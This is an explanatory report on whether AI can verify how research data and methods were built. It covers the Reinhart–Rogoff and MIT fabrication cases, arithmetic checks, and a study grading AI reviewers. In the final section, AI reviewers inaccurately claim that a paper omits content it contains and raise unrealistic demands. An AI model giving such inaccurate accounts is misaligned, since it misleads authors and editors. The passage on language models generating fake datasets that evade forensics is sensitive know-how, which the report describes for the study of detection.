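# Can AI check how other AI systems built their research data and methods?

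## What it means to check a study from its outputs

A quantitative study begins with raw records, such as survey answers, payroll entries or instrument readings, and ends with a published result. *Data construction* covers all the steps that produce a dataset a statistical program can use: collecting records, merging files, excluding cases, defining variables and handling missing values. Readers see little of this work. They see the *formal outputs*, the finished products that someone can inspect without knowing how they were made. These are a paper, its tables and statistics, code that runs or, in mathematics, a proof that compiles, meaning that a computer program has accepted every step.

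Reviewers have always had to judge the hidden part of a study from the visible part. The problem has grown since language models began to analyse data and write papers. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, cites Springer Nature's report that submissions rose by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. It also cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who save time by using AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) argues that if a researcher produces k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking effort available for each one falls roughly as 1/k. Polished prose, figures and citations are also weaker signs of reliability once they take almost no effort to generate, as *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification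 Layer* (2026) argues.

An obvious remedy is to have AI do the checking too. Whether AI can check how a study's data was built depends first on how much the study's outputs show about that process, as it would for a human checker.

### Two steps inside one result

Any such study has the form

output = analysis(construction(raw records))

Construction turns the raw records into a cleaned file, and analysis turns that file into a number, a table or a chart. (Real projects have more steps. *The role of metadata in reproducible computational research* (2020) traces the chain from raw data through "intermediate data structures" to statistical analysis and publication.) Someone who downloads the cleaned file and reruns the analysis tests only the analysis. Construction isn't rerun, so the result can't show whether the file was built correctly.

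In an invented example, a researcher studies whether a training course raises earnings. Four trained workers earn 20, 22, 24 and 0, an average of 16.5. The worker who earns 0 is unemployed. Four untrained workers earn 18, 20, 20 and 22, an average of 20, so the true gap is −3.5. The researcher then merges the list of participants with payroll records, keeping only people who appear in both files. The unemployed worker has no payroll record, so she drops out, which raises the trained average to 22 and changes the gap to +2.

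| | Trained | Untrained | Gap in averages | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight workers | 20, 22, 24, 0 | 18, 20, 20, 22 | −3.5 | +1 |
| After the merge | 20, 22, 24 | 18, 20, 20, 22 | +2 | +2 |

The code runs cleanly, and anyone who starts from the merged file gets +2 again. Comparing the average with the median doesn't reveal the problem either. With all eight workers, the two differ even in sign, which would send a careful analyst back to check the zero. But the merge dropped one worker, and for the remaining seven the average and median are the same, so nothing prompts that check.

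The seven-row file could be right or wrong, depending on the paper's question and why the fourth trained worker is missing. It is the right file for a paper about the pay of people in work. It is also right if a clerk put her on the list by mistake and the researcher took her off. But the researcher may instead have seen −3.5, disliked it and deleted her. An accident, a sound correction and misconduct can all leave the same seven rows, with the same code and the same printed result.

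### Re-running, varying, repeating and auditing

Fields use the terms for these checks in different and sometimes contradictory ways, as the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) observed. The usage here closely follows *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023).

*Reproduction* means obtaining the published numbers again from the same data, with the authors' code or with code rewritten from the paper. Dreber and Johannesson distinguish "computational" from "recreate" reproduction. In computational reproduction, the checker runs the authors' posted code on their posted data. In recreate reproduction, the checker has the paper and the same raw data or data source, but lacks the analysis code, the dataset it ran on, or both. Only a checker who lacks the analysis dataset has to construct it again.

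A *robustness check* repeats an analysis with a different defensible choice to see whether the result holds. It may try two or three alternatives, or every combination of plausible ones, which methodologists call a multiverse analysis. Competent people can make very different choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 studies, on the premise that a single dataset can have several justifiable analyses. But a robustness check tests how a study's data and methods were built only if it varies a choice made while building them, and the checker must have the records needed to vary that choice. Replacing the average with the median in the merged payroll file varies a choice made after the file was built and uses none of the records behind it.

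*Replication* tests the same claim on new data. For many purposes it is the most demanding of the three, but it can still miss this error. A second team that recruits new workers but copies the payroll merge will drop the unemployed from the data again.

An *audit* examines which steps the researchers took, in what order and on what grounds, without necessarily computing a new estimate. In the payroll study, an auditor would inspect the merge to find out what happened to the eighth worker.

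Some evidence suggests that reconstructing a study's dataset is much harder than rerunning its analysis. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* summarises a project in which 128 researchers examined 600 social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. With the authors' data and code, analysts matched the published numbers exactly for 77% of papers. When they had to rebuild the dataset from an original source, such as a census bureau, using the authors' description of how they had prepared it, they matched the numbers for about 11%. The two groups of papers may differ in other ways, so dataset construction may not explain the whole drop. According to the summary, a successful reproduction confirms precise reporting but does not establish that the measurements are valid or the finding is true.

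Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of replications*, randomly split 85 teams into two groups and asked all of them to redo one published study of immigration and policy preferences from the same starting data. Teams given the original study and its code matched its numbers to the second decimal place 76.9% of the time, while teams given only a description of the method and results did so 48.1% of the time. Mistakes and small differences in procedure each explained part of the variation. A written account of a method evidently leaves out many details that change the numbers, though most teams in both groups agreed with the original on sign and statistical significance (95.7% and 89.3%, respectively).

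### What a checker may hold

The table below orders a checker's materials by how far back into the study they reach. Each row adds to the materials in the rows above it.

| Material | Errors it makes visible | In the payroll study |
|---|---|---|
| The paper | Contradictions in the argument, a method unsuited to the question, claims that outrun the evidence | Perhaps a doubt, if the text mentions payroll matching and the reader thinks of the unemployed |
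| Printed statistics | Counts that do not add up, averages or test results that cannot all be true | Three trained workers in the table, if the text says that four took the course |
| Code with cleaned data | Wrong formulas, misreported estimates, an analysis that departs from the described method | Nothing: the code returns +2 |
| Raw data with cleaning code | Lost rows, bad merges, miscoded variables, exclusions that the paper omits | Eight workers go in and seven come out |
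| Trace logs | Discarded runs, alternatives that the researcher tried and dropped, the order of the choices | Whether the researcher saw −3.5 before settling on +2 |
| The people or places the data came from | Faults in the raw records, and reasons that nobody wrote down | Whether the 0 means unemployment or a blank that a clerk filled in |

For the payroll error, the step that matters is from the third row to the fourth. A *replication package*, the data and code that authors deposit with a paper, does not always include the raw records, and a package that starts from the cleaned file does not cover that step. Cleaning code is valuable even in poor condition. *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* reports that code that no longer ran still helped to reconstruct results, because messy code can document exclusions that are otherwise unclear.

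A *trace log* is the step-by-step record of what a research system did, including runs left out of the paper. The statistician Roger Peng, whom the National Academies quote, wrote that every computational experiment has such a record "in theory". In practice, a person who deletes a spreadsheet row by hand leaves no trace of it. Software that does research on its own could in principle log everything, and auditors of two such systems have worked both with and without the logs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to repeat a run.

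Even a full log has limits. It can show that a row disappeared at a certain step without showing whether it ought to have.

### AI as author and as checker

This report refers to three kinds of software. An *AI research system* is built on language models and plans a study, runs it and writes the paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that produced papers for about $15 each and another that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous running. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, writes code and runs it over many steps. An *AI reviewer* is a language model asked to assess a paper as a peer reviewer would. Kong and colleagues warn that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm, and that automated reviews can be coherent but too lenient. An AI-generated study and an AI review of it could therefore both look sound and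 still be flawed.

Scoring a checker requires both its *true positive rate*, the share of flawed work it flags, and its *false positive rate*, the share of sound work it flags. Both matter because sound papers may far outnumber flawed ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers have a construction error, and a checker has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 of the flawed papers and 95 of the sound ones, so fewer than a third of the papers it flags are flawed.

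The usual measures for individual errors are *precision*, the share of flagged errors that are real, and *recall*, the share of real errors that are flagged. If a paper contains five errors and the checker lists eight, of which four are real, precision is 50% and recall is 80%. People who verify computer proofs use similar terms. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it flags only real faults, and ranks completeness as more important. A journal editor with a thousand manuscripts and few reviewers might well rank soundness higher.

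In the payroll example, suppose two studies have the same seven rows, code and paper. In one, a merge dropped an unemployed worker. In the other, the researcher rightly removed someone who had never been in the study. A checker that sees only these outputs, however intelligent, has no basis for treating the two studies differently, so across such pairs its true positive rate must equal its false positive rate. Real studies usually provide more evidence, such as a sample size that looks low or a distribution with a suspicious gap. How well a checker can use that evidence is an empirical question.

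### Whether checking is easier than producing

The optimistic view is that outputs can be enough, because checking work is easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the general argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, and any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, though it takes a team of engineers years to build. Preparation can make checking even easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest or test cases do for code. Something similar could be true of data. One line that counts the rows before and after every merge would have exposed the missing worker, and a checker could reject any study without such a line. A checker also doesn't need to redo the whole study to find a fault, and once somebody points to the merge, confirming the problem takes a minute.

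However, Wei's exceptions resemble data construction. He notes that understanding and verifying another person's data processing program can take as long as writing one, and that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to propose. He also lists objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, among the properties that make a task verifiable. But economists can disagree about whether a study of training should count the unemployed as earning zero. Confirming one reported error also takes much less work than showing that no step contains an error.

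The opposing position is that judging a construction requires knowing why the researchers made each choice. Universities already apply a similar principle at doctoral defences, where candidates must explain their research and defend its consequential decisions. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that checks left undone before the defence pass to examiners and reviewers, who lack the researchers' time and context. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) proposes that projects record how claims, evidence and assumptions support one another, since a paper leaves out much of that structure. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that AI is most credible as a verifier when it produces evidence trails that people can inspect. All three are proposals, and none measures how many more errors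 a checker catches when it is given the researchers' reasons.

One can fairly object to this position too, because researchers can make up good reasons afterwards, and a language model can do so fluently. Many construction errors also have no reason behind them. Nobody decided to drop the unemployed worker, and a checker can find that she is missing by counting rows, without interviewing anyone. Reasons seem to matter most where the choice was deliberate and could have gone either way, as with the worker a researcher struck off the list.

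The two positions predict different results when people or AI systems try to check research. If outputs are enough, a capable checker with the paper and the code should find most construction errors without flagging sound work, and raw data, logs or a talk with the authors should add little. If the reasons are indispensable, the checker should mostly miss errors that only those materials expose, and a stronger model reading the same paper should still miss them.

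## What human readers missed in two finished papers

Two famous cases from economics show what human experts can miss when they judge a finished paper. One paper used real data, but its averages depended on a spreadsheet error and on choices that readers couldn't see. The other used company data that may never have existed.

### Public debt and growth

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt". They sorted the yearly records of 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to GDP (the value of what a country produces in a year) and compared average growth across the groups. For 1946 to 2009, growth averaged 4.1% a year where debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1% where debt exceeded 90%. Governments that wanted to cut spending used the paper as a main justification. A 2013 budget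 plan that the US House of Representatives passed cited no other evidence on the consequences of high public debt.

Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results. His professor Robert Pollin at first assumed Herndon was wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their country data online with full sources. But according to *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), the posted files didn't show which series, years and methods the paper had used. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet on request. With it, the critics could closely match the published figures, and they found three faults.

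The best known error is a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 of the sheet instead of rows 30 to 49. It left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries alphabetically. Belgium's omission mattered most because the country had 25 years of debt above 90% of GDP, with average growth of 2.6% in those years.

The calculation also left out high-debt years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and the paper didn't mention the omission. It kept the same period for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four years. New Zealand's growth in its four missing years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. Without them, its only year in the high-debt group was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Together, the formula and the missing years cut the high-debt group from 110 country-years (one country in one year) to 71.

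Finally, Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's high-debt years first and then averaged the countries, so that every country counted equally however many years it contributed. Britain spent 19 years in the group, with average growth of 2.4%. For Britain and New Zealand alone, the two ways of averaging give

by country: (−7.6 + 2.4) / 2 = −2.6%

by year: (−7.6 + 19 × 2.4) / 20 = 1.9%

Seven countries remained in the published calculation. Their averages were 2.9% for Greece, 2.4% for Ireland and for Britain, 1.0% for Italy, 0.7% for Japan, −2.0% for the United States and −7.9% for New Zealand. The last figure should have been −7.6%, but somebody miscopied it between sheets. The average across the seven countries was about −0.1%, and a single year in New Zealand made it negative. Using New Zealand's five-year average of 2.6% instead raises it to 1.4%.

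Using all the available years and counting each one equally, Herndon and his co-authors put growth in the high-debt group at 2.2%, against 3.2% in the group below it. High-debt countries still grew more slowly, but the collapse had gone. Their recalculations also show how the faults combined:

| Fault | Growth in the high-debt group with only this fault | Growth with only this fault corrected |
|---|---|---|
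| Formula skips five countries | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Postwar years missing | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Equal weight per country | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The figure is 2.2% with none of the three faults and 0.0% with all of them. The copying slip lowers it further, to −0.1%. Each fault on its own lowers the figure by only 0.3 points, so a checker who started from the correct calculation and varied one choice at a time would have called all three harmless. Correcting the formula error, which made the case famous, changed the published figure the least.

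### What the spreadsheet left open

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error the night they received the critique, and rejected the other two charges. In *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they complain that the critics ignored their median estimates, which are less sensitive to extreme values and which they had always used in public. They say archival research involves "constant judgments at every step". They had left out Spain in the 1960s because their sources disagreed, although its low debt and fast growth would have strengthened their result.

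In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) replies that weighting countries equally is normal in international finance because it keeps one country's peculiarities from dominating. He adds that weighting accounts for most of the gap between the two results, which fits the last column of the table. The critics grant that 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year, since growth in neighbouring years tends to be related, but they object that the original paper never made this argument. Equal weighting seems defensible in general, but much less so when one of seven countries contributes a single, very unusual year.

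The spreadsheet showed that New Zealand's years were missing but not why, since an oversight and a cautious decision would have left the same gap. Herndon and colleagues call the exclusions deliberate. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) restore 1948 and 1949 and describe the change as a coding correction, while Rogoff writes in his FAQ that the postwar sample left out observations whose data were still uncertain.

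Checking every cell of the spreadsheet also would not have shown whether the source figures were right. That required comparing them with other records. The database that the 2010 paper used puts a New Zealand boom and bust in 1950 and 1951. The country's own historical statistics put it a year later, and official GDP figures only begin in 1955. In the errata, average growth in the high-debt group is 1.0% with the original source and 2.0% with the other. The median is 1.9% with the original source and 2.5% with the other, compared with 2.9% in the next-lower debt group. Switching sources therefore raised the average by one percentage point, three times as much as correcting the formula did. Rogoff later said the original New Zealand data probably contained a transcription error.

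The printed figures contained clues. In the three lower debt groups, the published mean and median differed by at most 0.2 points. In the top group the mean was −0.1% and the median 1.6%, which suggests an extreme value. The critics also noticed that the paper's bar chart and appendix table gave different growth figures for the 60–90% group, roughly 3.4% in one and 2.8% in the other. An alert referee could have asked about either clue. But neither is specific to row 44 or the missing years, and a real economic collapse in one country would have produced the same gap between mean and median.

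### AI in a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a working paper called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. It reported that discoveries of new materials rose by 44%, patents by 39% and product prototypes by 17%, and that the most successful scientists gained the most. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called the work "fantastic", and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at the National Bureau of Economic Research and submitted it to *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal.

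In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who knew the industry and had worked at Amazon and Goldman Sachs, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor at MIT with doubts about the study. *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by Dugan and Lahart in *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he thought the technology was too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with as many scientists as the study described, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. At the end of that month Corning filed a complaint about the web domain corningresearch.com. The UN agency that handled the complaint found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain.

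In May 2025, after a confidential review, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT withheld the outcome on privacy grounds. Corning and 3M told the *Journal* that they had neither run the experiment nor shared data with the student. Dugan and Lahart write that he appears to have invented the entire study. He told fellow students in a message that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

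Readers could not tell from the tables which of these accounts was true. If a company had really run the experiment and recorded these results, an honest paper would have reported the same percentages and significance levels. Extra regressions and appendices didn't help, because they all used the same data file.

A specialist might have grown suspicious from the text alone. BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, lists several warning signs. The laboratory spread its staff across unrelated fields more evenly than real companies do, and nearly every test gave a clear result. The paper measured the novelty of metals, polymers and other materials with a single similarity score, though such scores aren't comparable between classes of material, and the distribution of those scores looked like a chart from an earlier study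 of drugs. These are good reasons to demand proof, though an honest but naive economist could also have invented a meaningless similarity score. The post appeared on the day of MIT's announcement, and its author admits he had the benefit of hindsight. He had skipped the paper when the press first covered it because its findings seemed unsurprising.

Earlier drafts would have been more useful, because readers who saw only the last version couldn't have known to ask about the changes. A version from April 2024 put the scientists in 421 teams, and one from September put them in 221. The share of idea generation that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Data cleaning can legitimately remove 200 teams, but the author should then be able to say which ones and why.

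### Arithmetic checks on printed numbers

Some errors are visible because a paper's printed numbers contradict one another. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a simple check for such errors, named for "granularity-related inconsistency of means." Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7. Their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. A paper that reports 3.47 must be wrong somewhere, since a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. A reported mean passes the test if some whole number divided by the sample size rounds to it.

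The test works best on small samples. With 20 answers, only one in five two-decimal values is possible, so a mean typed at random would usually fail. With 100 or more answers, the possible means are no more than 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal value passes. Averaging several questions per person also weakens the test, because 20 people who each answer five questions supply 100 numbers. *GRIMMER*, part of the manual for the free software package scrutiny, explains a related test that checks standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the mean.

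Brown and Heathers could apply GRIM to 71 of 260 recent psychology articles. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean, and 16 had several. Failing the test doesn't establish misconduct, or even that the mean is wrong. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, stresses that the observations must be whole numbers and the sample size known. If one of the 20 people skipped the question and the other 19 answers add up to 66, the mean is 3.47 after all. GRIM can therefore sometimes expose an unreported step in data construction, such as an exclusion, but only when the paper prints the wrong sample size.

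Statcheck is a program that checks whether the p-values in a paper match the test results reported with them. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that usually depends on sample size. For example, a t-statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.036. If the paper reports 0.01 instead, statcheck flags it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that when statcheck's developers ran it on about 250,000 p-values, about half of the papers had at least one that didn't match.

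Both tools take little compute and need no language model, but they only compare one printed number with another. When a program computes the mean, the sample size and the p-value from a single file, the results will agree even if the file is truncated or invented. In the payroll example, the three workers left after the merge earn 66 in total, an average of exactly 22, which passes GRIM. GRIM doesn't apply to the Reinhart–Rogoff growth rates because they are not whole numbers, and a table of averages contains nothing for statcheck to recompute. The MIT paper did include survey answers on a scale of 1 to 10, but any average would have passed GRIM if more than a hundred of the 1,018 scientists replied.

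*TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which presents a detector for AI-fabricated tables, calls GRIM and statcheck powerful when their assumptions hold, but says they were never designed for papers that a language model can write in full, including the tables. GRIM could still catch invented means that a model types straight into a table, but the means will pass if the model first invents a dataset and then runs ordinary statistical software on it.

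### Data that language models invent

Checkers who obtain the dataset can look for more signs of fabrication. People who make up measurements tend to avoid repeated and extreme values, and copying a block of figures makes the same sequence appear again further down. Il Foglio's opinion article *To rid ourselves of corrupt science, we need even more science* (2026) argues that such forensic methods look for traces of how a forger worked, and that generative models leave none. The article doesn't test this claim, and the findings of the available studies are more mixed.

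In 2023 Nature asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to screen a fake clinical dataset that researchers had made with GPT-4. It failed the screening because many participants had names that didn't fit their recorded sex, and measurements of eyesight before and after surgery showed no correlation. Wilkinson said the dataset still looked real to an untrained eye.

Two years later, in *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such flaws. They produced 12 datasets with GPT-4o, then used a customised version of ChatGPT to refine them into 12 more. The unrefined files contained 103 signs of fakery, including weekend clinic visits and ages that didn't match, according to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*. The researchers concluded that a sophisticated enough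 custom model can produce datasets that pass forensic analysis. The study covered only 24 datasets, so it shows that this can be done, but not how often an ordinary forger would succeed. Most of the flaws Scimex lists are also easy to fix for someone who knows checkers will look for them.

Newer models can still produce flawed data. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash summary statistics for patients with hip fractures and asked for matching patient records. The average age in the generated datasets was 85.6 to 85.8 years, against 85.6 in the real data. Real patients averaged 15.9 on one admission score. Gemini's dataset matched that average exactly, but GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 4.9. Correlations and regression results, which the prompts had not supplied, differed substantially from the real ones in all three datasets.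 The task was not to fool a checker, though, and the researchers could measure these discrepancies because they had the real records, which a referee with a suspicious dataset usually lacks.

Physics can sometimes supply the missing comparison. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) examined artificial measurements of voltage and current whose summary statistics looked plausible. Under Ohm's law, voltage equals current times resistance, and measurements from real instruments always deviate from this slightly. Real deviations would have been around 10⁻³ ohm, but those in the artificial data were around 10⁻¹⁷, far too small for any instrument. The paper argues more generally that many different processes can produce the same averages and correlations, but only some of them obey the laws that govern real data. A checker who knows the law can test for it directly, but no comparable law fixes what a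 trained worker should earn or how many patents a laboratory should file.

The Il Foglio article proposes certifying data at the source instead, with instruments that sign and time-stamp each file as they record it, so an inspector can trace a published table back to the original measurement. A company could do the same with its personnel and patent records, which would have made the MIT paper much harder to pass off as genuine. Certification would not have caught Reinhart and Rogoff's errors, such as the formula that stopped at row 44, because they occurred after the data had reached the spreadsheet.

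## AI reviewers reading scientific papers and their code

Readers of the Reinhart–Rogoff paper did not have its spreadsheet, and referees who receive a study's code rarely have time to read it. An AI reviewer can open hundreds of files for a single review, so it might catch faults that human referees miss. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested how good such reviews are in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* by asking 45 scientists to grade human and AI criticisms of the same 82 papers.

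### How the scientists graded the reviews

The 82 papers come from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. Thirty-eight are in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. Kim and colleagues needed papers whose original referee reports were public and whose authors had posted the manuscript before review, so that AI and human reviewers would judge the same text. They also needed a scientist from the right subfield to grade each set of reviews. All of the papers eventually passed peer review, so the study provides little evidence about papers that a journal should reject.

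The human reviews were the first-round reports of up to three official referees per paper. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each working as an agent in a folder with the manuscript and its figures. The folder also held supplementary files for 83% of papers and source code for 74%. The agents could run commands, write test programs and search the web, but Kim and colleagues blocked the publisher's sites so that the agents couldn't look up the published version or the referees' reports. The folders did not normally include raw data, though Kim and colleagues instructed the agents to download datasets if they needed them to run the code.

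Each agent could make at most five criticisms per paper and had to support them with quotations. Kim and colleagues also split the human reports into single criticisms, which made 2,960 in all, and the scientists spent 469 hours grading them. They first judged whether each criticism's main point was correct, and marked it incorrect if they had even slight doubt. They rated correct criticisms from 0 to 2 for significance, then judged whether those scoring at least 1 had sufficient evidence. A "fully positive" criticism is correct, scores 2 for significance and has sufficient evidence.

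| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong, compared with one in thirteen of the best human referee's. But when the AI reviewers were right, they tended to raise more important points. In the last column, GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is statistically significant, while the other two models' smaller leads could be due to chance.

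Two features of the study make that lead somewhat less convincing. First, the limit of five criticisms may well have helped the AI reviewers, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a stricter bar for them. The agents had instructions to leave out minor points, whereas the human referees averaged almost nine criticisms each and had no reason to omit typos and small requests. A referee who sent in only her five best points might also have scored higher. Second, the grading wasn't blind, since the survey form identified which reviewers were AI and their criticisms had a distinctive layout.

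The graders also disagreed with one another. For 27 papers, a second scientist independently graded the same criticisms. The two gave the same verdict on correctness 85.8% of the time, but because both marked most criticisms correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, by the usual calculation. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure designed for such lopsided data, which puts agreement at 0.82 out of 1. The graders disagreed most about significance, giving the same verdict only 59.9% of the time, and GPT-5.2's advantage over the best referee depends heavily on the significance grades.

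AI reviewers noticed many of the same problems as humans. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human referee's criticisms, about as many as another human did (25.8%). Together, the three AI reviewers raised 46.3% of the human criticisms, though they commented on the same part of the paper for 83.0%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human referee raised, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct.

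AI reviewers made the same criticisms as one another much more often than human reviewers did. Randomly chosen criticisms from two reviews of the same paper matched 20.9% of the time when different AI models wrote the reviews, and 3.4% of the time when different people did. GPT-5.4 did the matching, and it agreed with human labels on 92.7% of a 164-pair sample. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms than one might hope, and other models may well miss a fault that one model overlooks.

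### Finding contradictions in the code

The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), and next for reading the code (28 comments). Reading the code exposed programming bugs and data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training data. Leakage is an error in data construction, and the manuscript alone may not reveal it.

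One paper used neural networks to calculate the wavefunction of a solid, the mathematical description of its electrons. Electrons have one of two spins, up or down. A formula in the main text multiplied two determinants, one for each spin, but the algorithm printed in the paper multiplied two identical determinants. GPT-5.2 opened the code and found a function that could use either a single large determinant for all the electrons or a separate one for each spin. The choice can affect the accuracy and stability of the calculation, and readers couldn't tell which version the paper used. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who graded the criticism was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

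GPT-5.2 could find this problem because the formula, the algorithm and the code were all in its folder. It needed enough physics to see that they were inconsistent, but it didn't need to know anything about the study beyond what was written down. If the payroll paper stated that it would include every participant, a reviewer could find its error in the same way, by comparing that statement with the cleaning code, but only if the reviewer had the code.

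Even in the wavefunction paper, the function contained two possible calculations and didn't show which one had produced the published results. A reviewer would need the settings or a log of the original run to find out.

A second case shows the same limit. An AI reviewer examined a method for speeding up simulations of molecules. The program repeatedly solves an equation involving a matrix, which can become nearly singular as the program adds similar molecular shapes. The equation then can't be solved reliably. The reviewer saw that the code passed the matrix to a standard solver without checking it first, so it tried the solver on a singular matrix and got an error. Few referees would have run this test. It showed that the program could fail, but not that any of the published simulations had come close to failing. The reviewer asked the authors to report how close the matrix came to being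 singular in their own runs, since neither the paper nor the code recorded this.

### Knowing what is normal in a field

The scientists also made 260 comments on weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 categories. The largest category, with 54 comments, was that AI reviewers treated accepted practice in a field as a flaw. Another 46 comments were about excessive or unrealistic demands, and 37 were about AI reviewers saying that something was missing from a paper when it was there. The scientists also complained that the three AI reviewers repeated one another (28 comments) and that reviews were vague or wordy (24).

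Judging several of these complaints required specialist knowledge of the data. In an agricultural ecology paper, the main variables explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to projecting species losses of up to 89% from such weak models. The grader, who found 36% impressive, wrote, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" Ecological records from many studies are very noisy, so a figure that would be poor for a laboratory experiment can be good for field data. That answers the complaint about the 36%, but it is a weaker defence of global projections from a model that explains 5%.

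In a review of a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 wrote that outsiders couldn't reproduce the measurement because the authors hadn't published the values they had taken from simulations. The grader agreed that the values were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such material internally and nobody expects authors to release it. That is a good answer for a journal deciding whether to publish, but an outsider who wants to check how the measurement was made still lacks the values.

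A similar question came up with a study that used maps of gene expression and other features of healthy brains to explain brain abnormalities in patients with psychiatric and neurological disorders. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that the disorders themselves may change those features. The grader considered this accurate but unconstructive because the researchers had no realistic way to fix the problem. Kim and colleagues add that no comparable maps of patients' brains exist. They count the comment as a weakness because it treated an unavoidable limitation as a question of validity. But a dataset can be unsuitable even when nobody has a better one, and a reader deciding how far to trust the result would want to know that.

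These examples suggest that the largest categories are hard to treat as simple counts of the AI reviewer's errors. The reviewer was often right about the facts, and the dispute was over how much the fault mattered or whether anyone could be expected to fix it. A specialist's knowledge of what the field usually does is valuable, but the usual practice may itself be the problem.

The AI reviewers made plainer mistakes when they wrongly claimed that material was missing. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality in China for ignoring climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution there. The manuscript devoted eight lines and an equation to correcting the model values against observations as part of constructing its data. In another paper, on a powerful MRI scanner, Gemini 3.0 Pro overlooked the imaging methods because the section describing them had no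 heading, and reported that they were absent. Kim and colleagues blame such mistakes on the way agents handle long material. An agent that has read more than it can hold summarises the earlier part and loses details.

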